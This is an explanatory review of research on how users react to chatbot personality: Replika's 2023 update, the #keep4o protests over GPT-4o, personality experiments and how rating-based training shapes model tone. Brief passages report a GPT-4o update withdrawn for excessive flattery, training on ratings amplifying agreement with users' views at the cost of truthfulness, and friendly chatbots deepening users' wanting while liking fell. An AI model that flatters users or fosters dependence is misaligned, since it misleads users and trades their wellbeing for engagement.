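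The team's 2024 paper gives more detail on Replika, based on 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023. Negativity did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise in early 2023. The team also read 100 of the posts that its software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the companion. This suggests that the software overcounted sadness, but that most of the sadness concerned the update.

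Both studies show a rise in negative posts, but its size is less certain. Both put the share after the update at 38%, but the daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that it was about 25% before, almost twice the 13% in the later study. The difference probably comes from how the researchers selected and classified the posts.

The number of posts also quadrupled after the update, from 93 a day to 374. People who had rarely posted may have joined in because they were upset, so the share of negative posts could have risen sharply even if most regular users felt the same as before. Positive posts increased too, from 24 a day to 60, but many of the apparently joyful ones were jokes mocking the companion, fond memories or tips for getting round the filter.

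Two studies of the #keep4o hashtag on X looked more closely at people's reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, all coded by hand by two researchers. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed both. Almost 60% of posts fit none of the study's categories, so the percentages do not divide the protesters into groups. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each.

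Lai also distinguished anger at losing the choice of model from anger at losing GPT-4o itself. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Among posts that explicitly complained of lost choice, 31% also used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of other posts. Complaints about lost choice had no clear link to the language of grief and friendship. Lai concludes that the forced switch helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

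This conclusion rests on few posts. Only 72 explicitly complained of lost choice, and the whole difference came from 31 of them that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". People who write that a company forced something on them are likely to also mention their rights, so the correlation does not show that restoring the menu would have calmed the protest. It does suggest that some protesters objected partly to having no say in how OpenAI made the change, and they might have protested the removal of any familiar model.

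Wu's study is much larger and covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts with enough text to analyse included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
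|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The fairly even spread suggests that the protest combined several demands. In a separate analysis of posts containing a demand, the most common demands were for OpenAI to explain itself and accept responsibility (46%) and to restore or keep access to GPT-4o (42%). Demands for financial compensation or other redress appeared in only about 1%.

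Wu's percentages are provisional. Wu has compared the model's coding of reasons with that of other models and one human researcher on a sample of 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands in the same way. Better coding could easily change the ranking of the most common reasons, because several are within a few percentage points of each other.

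### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold or lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim by giving three OpenAI models the same conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, such as grief, panic attacks and a romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through every ten-turn scenario five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several clinical scales.

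| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were significantly better at recognising a crisis, but significantly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. In the scenario the authors considered most critical for safety, about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. On this evidence, some people were defending a model that was worse at noticing when a user was in danger.

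The study is weaker evidence about what the protesters missed. It tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring software, and the researchers did not compare the software's scores with those of human clinicians. They also told every model to "be warm", which may have reduced differences in manner that ordinary users would notice. All three averages were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

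The clinical scale measured whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, which is also different from the manner that users missed. A reply can do that and still seem stiff or short, and Engadget quotes some users complaining that GPT-5 answered "briefly and dryly". The result is therefore evidence against the literal claim that newer models had lost their empathy, but their personality may still have changed in ways that users disliked.

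### From protest to demand

The people who posted were not a random sample of customers. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and he expects their reactions to be more extreme than the average person's. The samples in the #keep4o studies are even more selective, because people used the hashtag mainly to support keeping GPT-4o. Customers who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the share of posts in favour of GPT-4o cannot be used to estimate the share of users who favoured it.

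The protests are better evidence of how strongly some people felt than of how many felt that way. Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, when, by OpenAI's figure, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman that month. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study equal about one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025. Most people who liked GPT-4o presumably never posted under the hashtag, so this ratio greatly underestimates demand, but it shows how few people can sustain a visible campaign for eight months.

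A small group may still matter commercially if its members pay more or stay longer than other customers. OpenAI's first reversal is consistent with this, since it restored GPT-4o only to paying users. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI could avoid a week of bad publicity by switching a working model back on. The second decision is easier to interpret, because OpenAI had said it would watch usage, and it retired the model when usage was low, despite a larger protest.

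Stronger evidence of demand would come from people who left or stopped paying. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit directly reduces a company's revenue, while voice may cost it nothing.

There are signs that some Replika customers wanted to leave. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 before the update to 321 after it, or from 0.1% of posts to 3.3%. Asking for a refund is a bigger step than expressing sadness, but mentioning one does not show that a post's author requested it, received it or stopped using the app. Luka let customers who had signed up before a certain date restore their original companions, which suggests that it took the risk of losing them seriously, though it offered them this option whether or not they had complained.

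There is less evidence that users left ChatGPT. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives, which included other companies' models and ways of keeping access to GPT-4o. Lai also found few accounts of people switching services. This might mean that the protesters were unwilling to leave and that OpenAI had little to lose. But analysing #keep4o posts would miss many people who did leave, because someone who cancelled a subscription on 8 August and moved to Gemini had no particular reason to keep posting under the hashtag.

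Another explanation, from Lai, is that many protesters had no alternative to switch to, because they regarded their companion as inseparable from the model. One user who had named a chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To that user, a rival's chatbot that imitated Rui's manner would not be Rui. By contrast, Lai notes, some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions on other services after it closed. If Lai is right, the fact that few users left does not show that they cared little, because no other company sold the product they wanted.

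When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers through its API, which lets other programs send messages to a model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API. They were leaving ChatGPT but remained OpenAI customers, so counting cancelled subscriptions would wrongly include them as lost customers. Their effort is better evidence of demand than a post on X because it took time and technical work.

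People may also leave a chatbot because they are too attached to it. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws on 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums to examine how people describe the end of a relationship with a chatbot. One man had enjoyed playing a prince protected by a female knight. He deleted the app because he was spending more and more time on it and had a wife and children he loved, but he felt empty afterwards.

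The same study found that users who chose the ending themselves expressed more closure than those who had it imposed on them. Users who thought a change was reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. OpenAI's first reversal may have had a similar effect on the second protest. The company had already brought GPT-4o back once after complaints, so users had reason to think complaining would work again. The surge in February 2026 could therefore partly reflect users' hope of succeeding, as well as how attached they were.

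Cancellation records would be stronger evidence than any collection of posts because they include people who never posted. OpenAI could, for example, compare subscribers who had mostly used GPT-4o before August 2025 with similar subscribers who had mostly used other models, and see which group cancelled more often after each change.

### A demand for the same character

Many protesters asked to keep a character they already knew. They praised GPT-4o for "continuity" and trust, wrote that using a new model was like meeting a new person, and named their movement #Keep4o. They wanted version stability as well as a warm personality. These demands are easy to confuse because an update that makes a chatbot colder frustrates both.

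De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. In one experiment, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that nothing had changed. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 after the cold update and 8 after no change. When the company also offered a way to get the original companion back, mourning after the cold update averaged 39.

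The option to revert reduced the harm but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, the option did slight harm, raising mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. Luka offered real users a similar option in March 2023, and the experiment suggests that it would have helped only partly.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined either that their companion had been improved or that it had not changed. One group read that it had become better at understanding emotional context and staying on topic. They agreed that it was more capable, but their average rating of how much it had become a different individual was 46 out of 100, compared with 18 among those who imagined no change. Their mourning score was only slightly higher, at 21 compared with 14. Another group read that the companion could now talk to thousands more users at once and was in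 love with over 600 of them. Their mourning score was 40.

These results suggest that users can perceive a loss of identity even in an update they consider an improvement, but that they grieve mainly when the change damages the relationship. Version stability therefore matters to them, but some changes matter more than others. Participants were reacting to a short description of an update, and might react differently after living with one for a month. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes supporting evidence from a survey of Replika users soon after the 2023 update, in which those who perceived more change in their companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health.

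The protest over GPT-4o fits the same pattern. Before retiring the model, OpenAI had given its newer models a friendly style and controls for warmth. If users had wanted only warmth, this should have satisfied many of them, and perhaps it did for the majority, who moved on. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, those who kept protesting argued that GPT-5.2, then the newest model, was not on the same wavelength as GPT-4o. They were also asking for fewer constraints, as they objected to added safety measures that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o.

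Some of their complaints were about unpredictability. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. A user who confided in GPT-4o could not easily predict when a different model would reply. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, about 21% opposed this kind of intervention, including changes to safety mechanisms and other settings. These users wanted to know which model would answer them, which is similar to what a business customer wants from a predictable assistant.

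Keeman and Keeman propose instead that users liked GPT-4o partly because it was unpredictable. Its scores varied more between conversations than GPT-5-mini's, and people tend to remember the most intense moments of an experience better than the average ones. On this account, users remembered GPT-4o's occasional strikingly perceptive replies, while GPT-5-mini seemed mechanical because it was reliably good.

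Keeman and Keeman did not test this idea on users, and their data give it only modest support. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.73, not much wider than GPT-5-mini's 0.63. The scores of o4-mini varied more, at 0.81, and nobody campaigned to keep it. Keeman and Keeman reply that developers used o4-mini mostly for automated work, so few people formed a bond with it. The spread differed much more in crisis detection, but users are unlikely to love a chatbot for sometimes missing a crisis. Even if the explanation is correct, users can enjoy variation in a model's replies and still want to keep the same version of the model.

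OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while it was in service, and in April 2025 withdrew one update that had made it excessively flattering. Users who asked for "the same" GPT-4o wanted to keep a character that had persisted through some changes, which suggests that they would accept small ones.

OpenAI did not sell a permanent version of that character. It offers developers dated copies of some models, which do not change after release, but Wu notes that the latest copy of GPT-4o is from November 2024. Developers could use the later version that people had talked to in ChatGPT only under a name whose underlying model OpenAI could change, and OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. As of August 2026, customers could not buy that exact version from OpenAI.

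## Experiments that vary a chatbot's personality

Protests are hard to interpret because only some users complain and an update usually changes several things at once. Experiments reduce both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so any difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot rather than from who uses it. Many of these experiments last a few minutes and end with a questionnaire, which captures a first impression. Two trials from 2025 lasted four weeks, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

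### How much personality people prefer

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) compared three versions of a text chatbot built on GPT-4o. Written instructions set all its Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to a low, medium or high level. The researchers recruited 150 American adults, 50 for each version, and gave each person up to ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with the chatbot. Participants then rated it on six measures, including intention to adopt, meaning whether they planned to start using or experimenting with it in the coming months.

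| Measure (top of scale) | Low | Medium | High | Effect size, medium vs low | Effect size, medium vs high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.28* | 0.25* |
| Likeability (5) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.38* | 0.31* |
| Human-likeness (5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 0.32* | 0.21 |
| Enjoyment (7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | 0.28* | 0.10 |
| Trust (7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | 0.29* | 0.15 |
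| Intention to adopt (7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | 0.32* | 0.23 |

The ratings are means, except the likeability ratings, which are medians. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

The medium version beat the low one on all six measures. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one from the medium group would report the stronger intention to adopt about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is clear, but the groups overlap a good deal.

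Rahman and Desai describe their results as an inverted U, in which ratings rise with personality and then fall when there is too much of it. The rise appears on every measure, but the fall is statistically significant only for intelligence and likeability. On the other four measures, the high-personality version also scored lower than the medium one, but the differences could be due to chance.

The two versions may still have differed on those four measures, because a study with 50 people per group could easily have missed a modest difference. The difference in intention to adopt narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, where the threshold was 0.05). The gap in enjoyment was so small, though, that ratings may have levelled off. The inverted U is therefore a reasonable description of the results for two measures, but it is only a guess for the others.

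The low version also differed from a plain assistant because it was low in conscientiousness and emotional stability as well as warmth. A person low in the first two would be careless and anxious. Participants may have disliked those traits, although several described the chatbot as flat and one wrote that it "didn't seem to have much of a personality". Because the study had no version without personality instructions, it does not show whether people prefer a moderate personality to an ordinary assistant. Some participants found the high version relatable, while one called it exhausting and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

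Dregger and colleagues did include an ordinary assistant in one of their experiments, in which 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. Some used GPT-4o without personality instructions. Others used a version with a serious manner or with one of three kinds of humour: friendly, self-deprecating or aggressive (sarcasm and teasing). Average satisfaction was 3.68 for the ordinary version, 3.69 for the serious one and 3.51 for the one with friendly humour, differences small enough to be due to chance. Aggressive humour lowered satisfaction to 2.77. Participants rated all three humorous versions as having a better sense of humour, but they did not enjoy those conversations reliably more.

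In that experiment, an unpleasant personality did harm, while a pleasant one had no measurable benefit. But GPT-4o has a personality even without instructions, and many of its users later campaigned to keep it. Adding friendly jokes to a chatbot that people already find agreeable may make little difference.

### Fit with the task and the user

The best personality may depend on what the user is doing. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people three assistants built on GPT-4.1: one energetic and sociable, one structured and careful, and one neutral in style. The researchers named them after planets and moons to avoid revealing their styles. Participants planned a holiday in Turkey, chose a smartphone and assessed claims about a three-day detox diet, using a different assistant for each task. They then rated their trust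 in the assistant and their willingness to rely on it.

| Task | Sociable | Careful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Smartphone shopping | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Health information | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

Each assistant came first in one task, and each one's simple average over the three tasks was between 5.0 and 5.2. A reader who saw only the averages might have concluded that personality does not matter.

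Participants' comments suggest why the ranking changed. Follow-up questions helped people who were still deciding what kind of holiday they wanted, but annoyed people who wanted a quick phone recommendation. One participant who used the sociable assistant for shopping had expected "more technical dialogue, less emotions". For the health task, people wanted evidence and links to research.

The result is tentative because only about nine people used each assistant for each task. Most participants were young men who studied or worked in computing. The sociable assistant also wrote longer responses, averaging 146 words compared with 90 for the careful one. Abukar and colleagues did not check the answers thoroughly for accuracy, so higher trust in the careful assistant does not mean that its health information was better.

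Participants strongly favoured being able to choose an assistant's style, and were almost as keen on one that adapts its style automatically. These are stated preferences, and people may rarely use a choice they say they value. When Microsoft offered Bing users a choice of tones, for example, most kept the default.

Preferences may also depend on the user's own personality, but researchers disagree about how. The similarity-attraction hypothesis is that people prefer a machine with a personality like theirs, while the complementarity hypothesis is that they prefer one with a different personality. For example, a disorganised person might value an organised assistant.

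Rahman and Desai review evidence for and against matching a chatbot's personality to the user's. In an experiment by Nass and Lee (2001), extraverted users preferred an extraverted computer voice, though the effect was weaker with text. Isbister and Nass (2000) found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Later, Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more willing to buy when a customer service chatbot was about as extraverted as they were. Spagnolli and colleagues tested a health assistant and found no significant benefit from matching its personality to the user's.

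Many earlier studies simply classed each user and chatbot as matching or not. Rahman and Desai instead calculated a similarity score from all five traits:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i - C_i)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the participant's score on trait *i*, from 1 to 5, and $C_i$ is the chatbot's level, which is 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. The largest possible distance is √80, so the match score runs from 0 for opposites to 1 for a perfect match. People with higher match scores rated the chatbot more favourably on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

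Most of this pattern could come from which version of the chatbot people used rather than how similar it was to them. Someone with the average traits of the study's participants would have a similarity score of about 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. The medium version was therefore both the most moderate and the most similar to a typical participant, so a simple correlation cannot show whether people liked its moderation or its similarity to them. When Rahman and Desai compared people who had used the same version, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and no significant variation in the other ratings they reported.

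Abukar and colleagues found somewhat clearer evidence of a match. The more extraverted participants were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the sociable assistant compared with the careful one. The effect on overall ratings was weaker and could have been due to chance. But participants with similar personalities often preferred different assistants, so a company that used a personality test to choose each customer's chatbot would often choose the wrong one.

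### Whether people like unpredictable machines

The experiments so far varied a chatbot's manner but not how easily users could predict its responses. Most of the relevant evidence on unpredictability comes from research on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human characteristics in nonhuman things. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported five studies of what causes this tendency. The studies varied either how unpredictable a machine or other nonhuman agent seemed or how much incentive people had to master it. In one study of unpredictability, summarised in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and they anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones significantly more.

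The studies tested part of a theory from *On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley and colleagues. According to the theory, people anthropomorphise partly because they want to understand and predict what is around them, a desire psychologists call effectance motivation. Knowledge of other people is a convenient tool for this. A driver whose car starts only on some mornings may call it stubborn, which gives a sort of explanation and even a prediction that it will fail to start again when it is cold.

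The theory therefore gives no reason to think that people like unpredictability. A driver who calls an unreliable car stubborn would presumably still prefer a reliable one. According to *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by Waytz, experiencing unpredictability commonly makes people want predictability and understanding. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, adds that people are more likely to anthropomorphise when they feel anxious about uncertainty or think it is important to predict what a machine will do. Seeing a machine as human-like can make it seem more predictable.

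*The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* applies the theory to movement. The hypothesis is that a robot making unpredictable movements should seem more human-like than one that moves in time with a person, because unpredictability gives an impression of autonomy. Even if this is correct, people might not want to work with such a robot.

*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared a robot that adapted its behaviour as it explored with one that reacted in a fixed way. The researchers expected the adaptive robot to seem more competent and more like an animal, but the differences were not significant. They thought the robot's quick adaptation had made it too unpredictable. Some participants preferred the other robot because its behaviour was stable.

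The participants had a practical reason to prefer the fixed robot. They had to stop the robot from falling off a table, and the fixed one approached the open edge less often, so it was easier to look after. Their preference may depend on how much trouble unpredictability causes the user. Ben Thompson, for instance, enjoyed Bing's erratic Sydney persona when nothing depended on its answers.

People can also prefer a chatbot that seems more human. In Rahman and Desai's experiment, people found the medium chatbot both more human-like and more likeable than the low one. The researchers had checked that each version expressed its assigned traits consistently, so the medium chatbot seemed more human-like because of its manner. A company can apparently make a chatbot seem more human without making it less predictable.

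These findings offer limited support for Keeman and Keeman's suggestion that people loved GPT-4o partly because its replies varied. Variation may have made GPT-4o seem more alive, but none of these experiments shows that people would choose a more variable chatbot over one that was equally warm but steadier.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The largest of the longer trials tested how people's feelings about a friendly chatbot change as they get used to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, modified the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot, as they defined it, jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences, discloses things about itself and shows personal interest in the user.

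They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a type of behaviour inside the model. If *h* is the model's internal state while it processes text and *v* is the steering vector, the modified state is

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where λ sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers could vary the behaviour in small steps, and participants could not easily override it by asking the chatbot to act differently.

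The trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal subjects or about British politics, and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. On average, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful.

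Ratings for engagement and likeability were highest at a moderate dose of about +0.5 and lower at +1. This trial is better evidence for an inverted U than Rahman and Desai's study because it had more participants and tested five levels. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of +0.28. If so, ordinary chatbots were already close to the level of friendliness people liked best, and making them much friendlier could put users off.

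The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People gradually found the friendly chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold chatbots would have caught up after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

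Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying gambling less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also ended the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by nearly 6 points.

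Liking and wanting therefore did diverge for the relationship-seeking chatbots, on average. Part of the divergence may reflect the end of the study, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers also sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked and wanted the chatbot more | 45% |
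| Wanted it more but liked it less | 23% |
| Liked and wanted it less | 18% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 14% |

For most people, liking and wanting moved in the same direction, but 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some of them had used the colder versions, so friendliness did not cause every case. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when people also used the relationship-seeking chatbot for emotional conversations.

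The study also measured wanting through behavior rather than a questionnaire. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for the moderately friendly version but also high for the coldest one, so on average the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly. Saying goodbye can express politeness as well as attachment, but people who did so had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations.

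The friendlier chatbots slightly improved people's mood after a conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month. A company that measured only attachment and future demand would still have considered the moderately friendly version a success.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and recorded how long they used it. One group typed to the ordinary chatbot. Another spoke to a version with a neutral voice and a professional manner, and the third spoke to a version with an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Separate software classified the chatbot's replies.

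| Version | Average use per day | Replies classified as empathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | 47% |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 29% |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 43% |

People spent significantly longer talking than typing, but this is weak evidence about personality because speech and text differ in many other ways. The text version was the most empathetic, and people used it least. Comparing the two voices is fairer. People talked to the engaging voice for 36 seconds longer each day than to the neutral one, or about 11%. They made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked it fewer factual questions, while they asked the neutral voice for advice and explanations more often. A company selling a companion app and one selling a work assistant might therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

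After adjusting for time spent, users of both the engaging and the neutral voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the trial, adds that people who were already highly dependent improved more with the engaging voice than with text. But longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use.

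This appears to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that friendlier chatbots increased attachment, but Kirk's team compared friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones. Fang's team compared the voices with ordinary GPT-4o, whose written replies were already full of empathy.

Across all versions, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether using one at all did harm or good.

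### From ratings to use

People may like one chatbot much more than another and still use both equally. In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) had 63 people play a drawing game with a robot that was either agreeable or snarky. Participants rated the agreeable robot 3.80 out of 5 for likeability and the snarky one 2.48. Yet they spent an average of 15.5 minutes with the agreeable robot and 17 minutes with the snarky one, a difference that could be due to chance. Motivation and game scores did not differ significantly either. Everyone had to play 12 rounds, which limited how much the times could differ, but people could chat between rounds for as long as they wanted.

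Rahman and Desai's results are similar. People rated the medium chatbot highest, but they exchanged about as many messages with the other two. Of the 50 people in each group, 41 finished planning the trip with the medium version, 44 with the low version and 45 with the high one.

Participants in experiments also have reasons to continue that ordinary users lack. Rahman and Desai paid theirs $12.50 an hour, so even someone who found the chatbot tiresome had a reason to keep going. Dregger and colleagues excluded 45 of the 217 participants in their humour experiment because they had exchanged too few messages with the chatbot or finished too quickly. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it could have hidden whether one kind of humour made more people give up early, which a company would want to know. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of participants completed the month, but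 they had agreed to a schedule of daily conversations, so the figure is weak evidence about retention in an ordinary product.

The four-week results also suggest that short experiments overestimate the lasting appeal of a friendly manner. A ten-minute conversation is more like the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial than the twentieth, by which time the friendlier chatbots had lost most of their advantage. Companies that train models on people's ratings of single conversations could overestimate that appeal for the same reason.

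Intention to adopt is a weak measure of adoption, because people can easily say they plan to use a chatbot and then not use it. Rahman and Desai did not check whether participants used one in the following months. Each participant had also tried only one version, with no price to consider and no rival to compare it with. Someone who intended to use the medium chatbot again might still have planned their next trip with the assistant already on their phone.

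## What users reward when they rate answers

Companies use ratings both to learn what people like and to train models, so ratings help determine how later chatbots behave. Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### How votes become a training signal

In preference training, a company typically shows people two answers to the same message and asks which is better. Nobody could compare every answer a chatbot might write, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the votes. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual way to connect scores with votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

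$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

How often one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores 0.4 higher, it wins 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60% of the time, and with a gap of 2, it wins 88% of the time. Training estimates the scores from votes. If warm answers win 60 out of 100 comparisons with plain answers that have the same content, the gap that best fits the votes is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4.

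The company then has the chatbot write many answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. A company can combine several scores. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things OpenAI considers, and says the weight given to each score shapes the chatbot's behaviour.

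Repeated training can turn a slight taste into a near-universal habit. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are warm and half are plain, that they are otherwise equally good, and that the warm ones score 0.4 higher. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, the share of warm answers after *n* rounds is

$$\text{share}_n = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4n}}$$

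The share is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. By then the chatbot has almost stopped writing the plain answer, even though raters in this example still give it four votes in ten, as they did at the start.

In real training, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and other rewards may discourage warmth. People may also stop liking warmth when there is too much of it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings peaked at a moderate level. However, a reward model trained only on votes on moderately warm answers may keep giving higher scores to gushing ones until the company collects new votes.

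Training on ratings can also amplify a preference for agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues of five models and the preference data used to train such systems. Answers that matched a user's stated view often received higher ratings, and training for those ratings could make a model less truthful.

### What Chatbot Arena voters prefer

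The largest public record of users' votes on chatbot answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a message, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site's operator, now called LMArena, turns the votes into a leaderboard using the Bradley–Terry statistical model. A gap of 0.4 between two chatbots' Bradley–Terry coefficients equals about 70 points on the leaderboard.

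Visitors write their own messages and vote before they learn which models they are comparing, so a company's reputation has little influence. But they choose to visit a site for testing chatbots, pay nothing and usually judge a short exchange. Their votes record which answer they preferred, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would adopt a product.

Presentation affects the votes. In August 2024 the Arena's researchers estimated its influence by adding a term to the formula:

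$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\beta d)}}$$

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A is, and β is the weight that voters appear to give it. The researchers included length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After they corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

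The correction relies on a correlation, so it may remove too much. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains something useful that the short one left out, and the formula cannot fully separate these reasons. The correction also ignored tone, which became the centre of a dispute the following spring.

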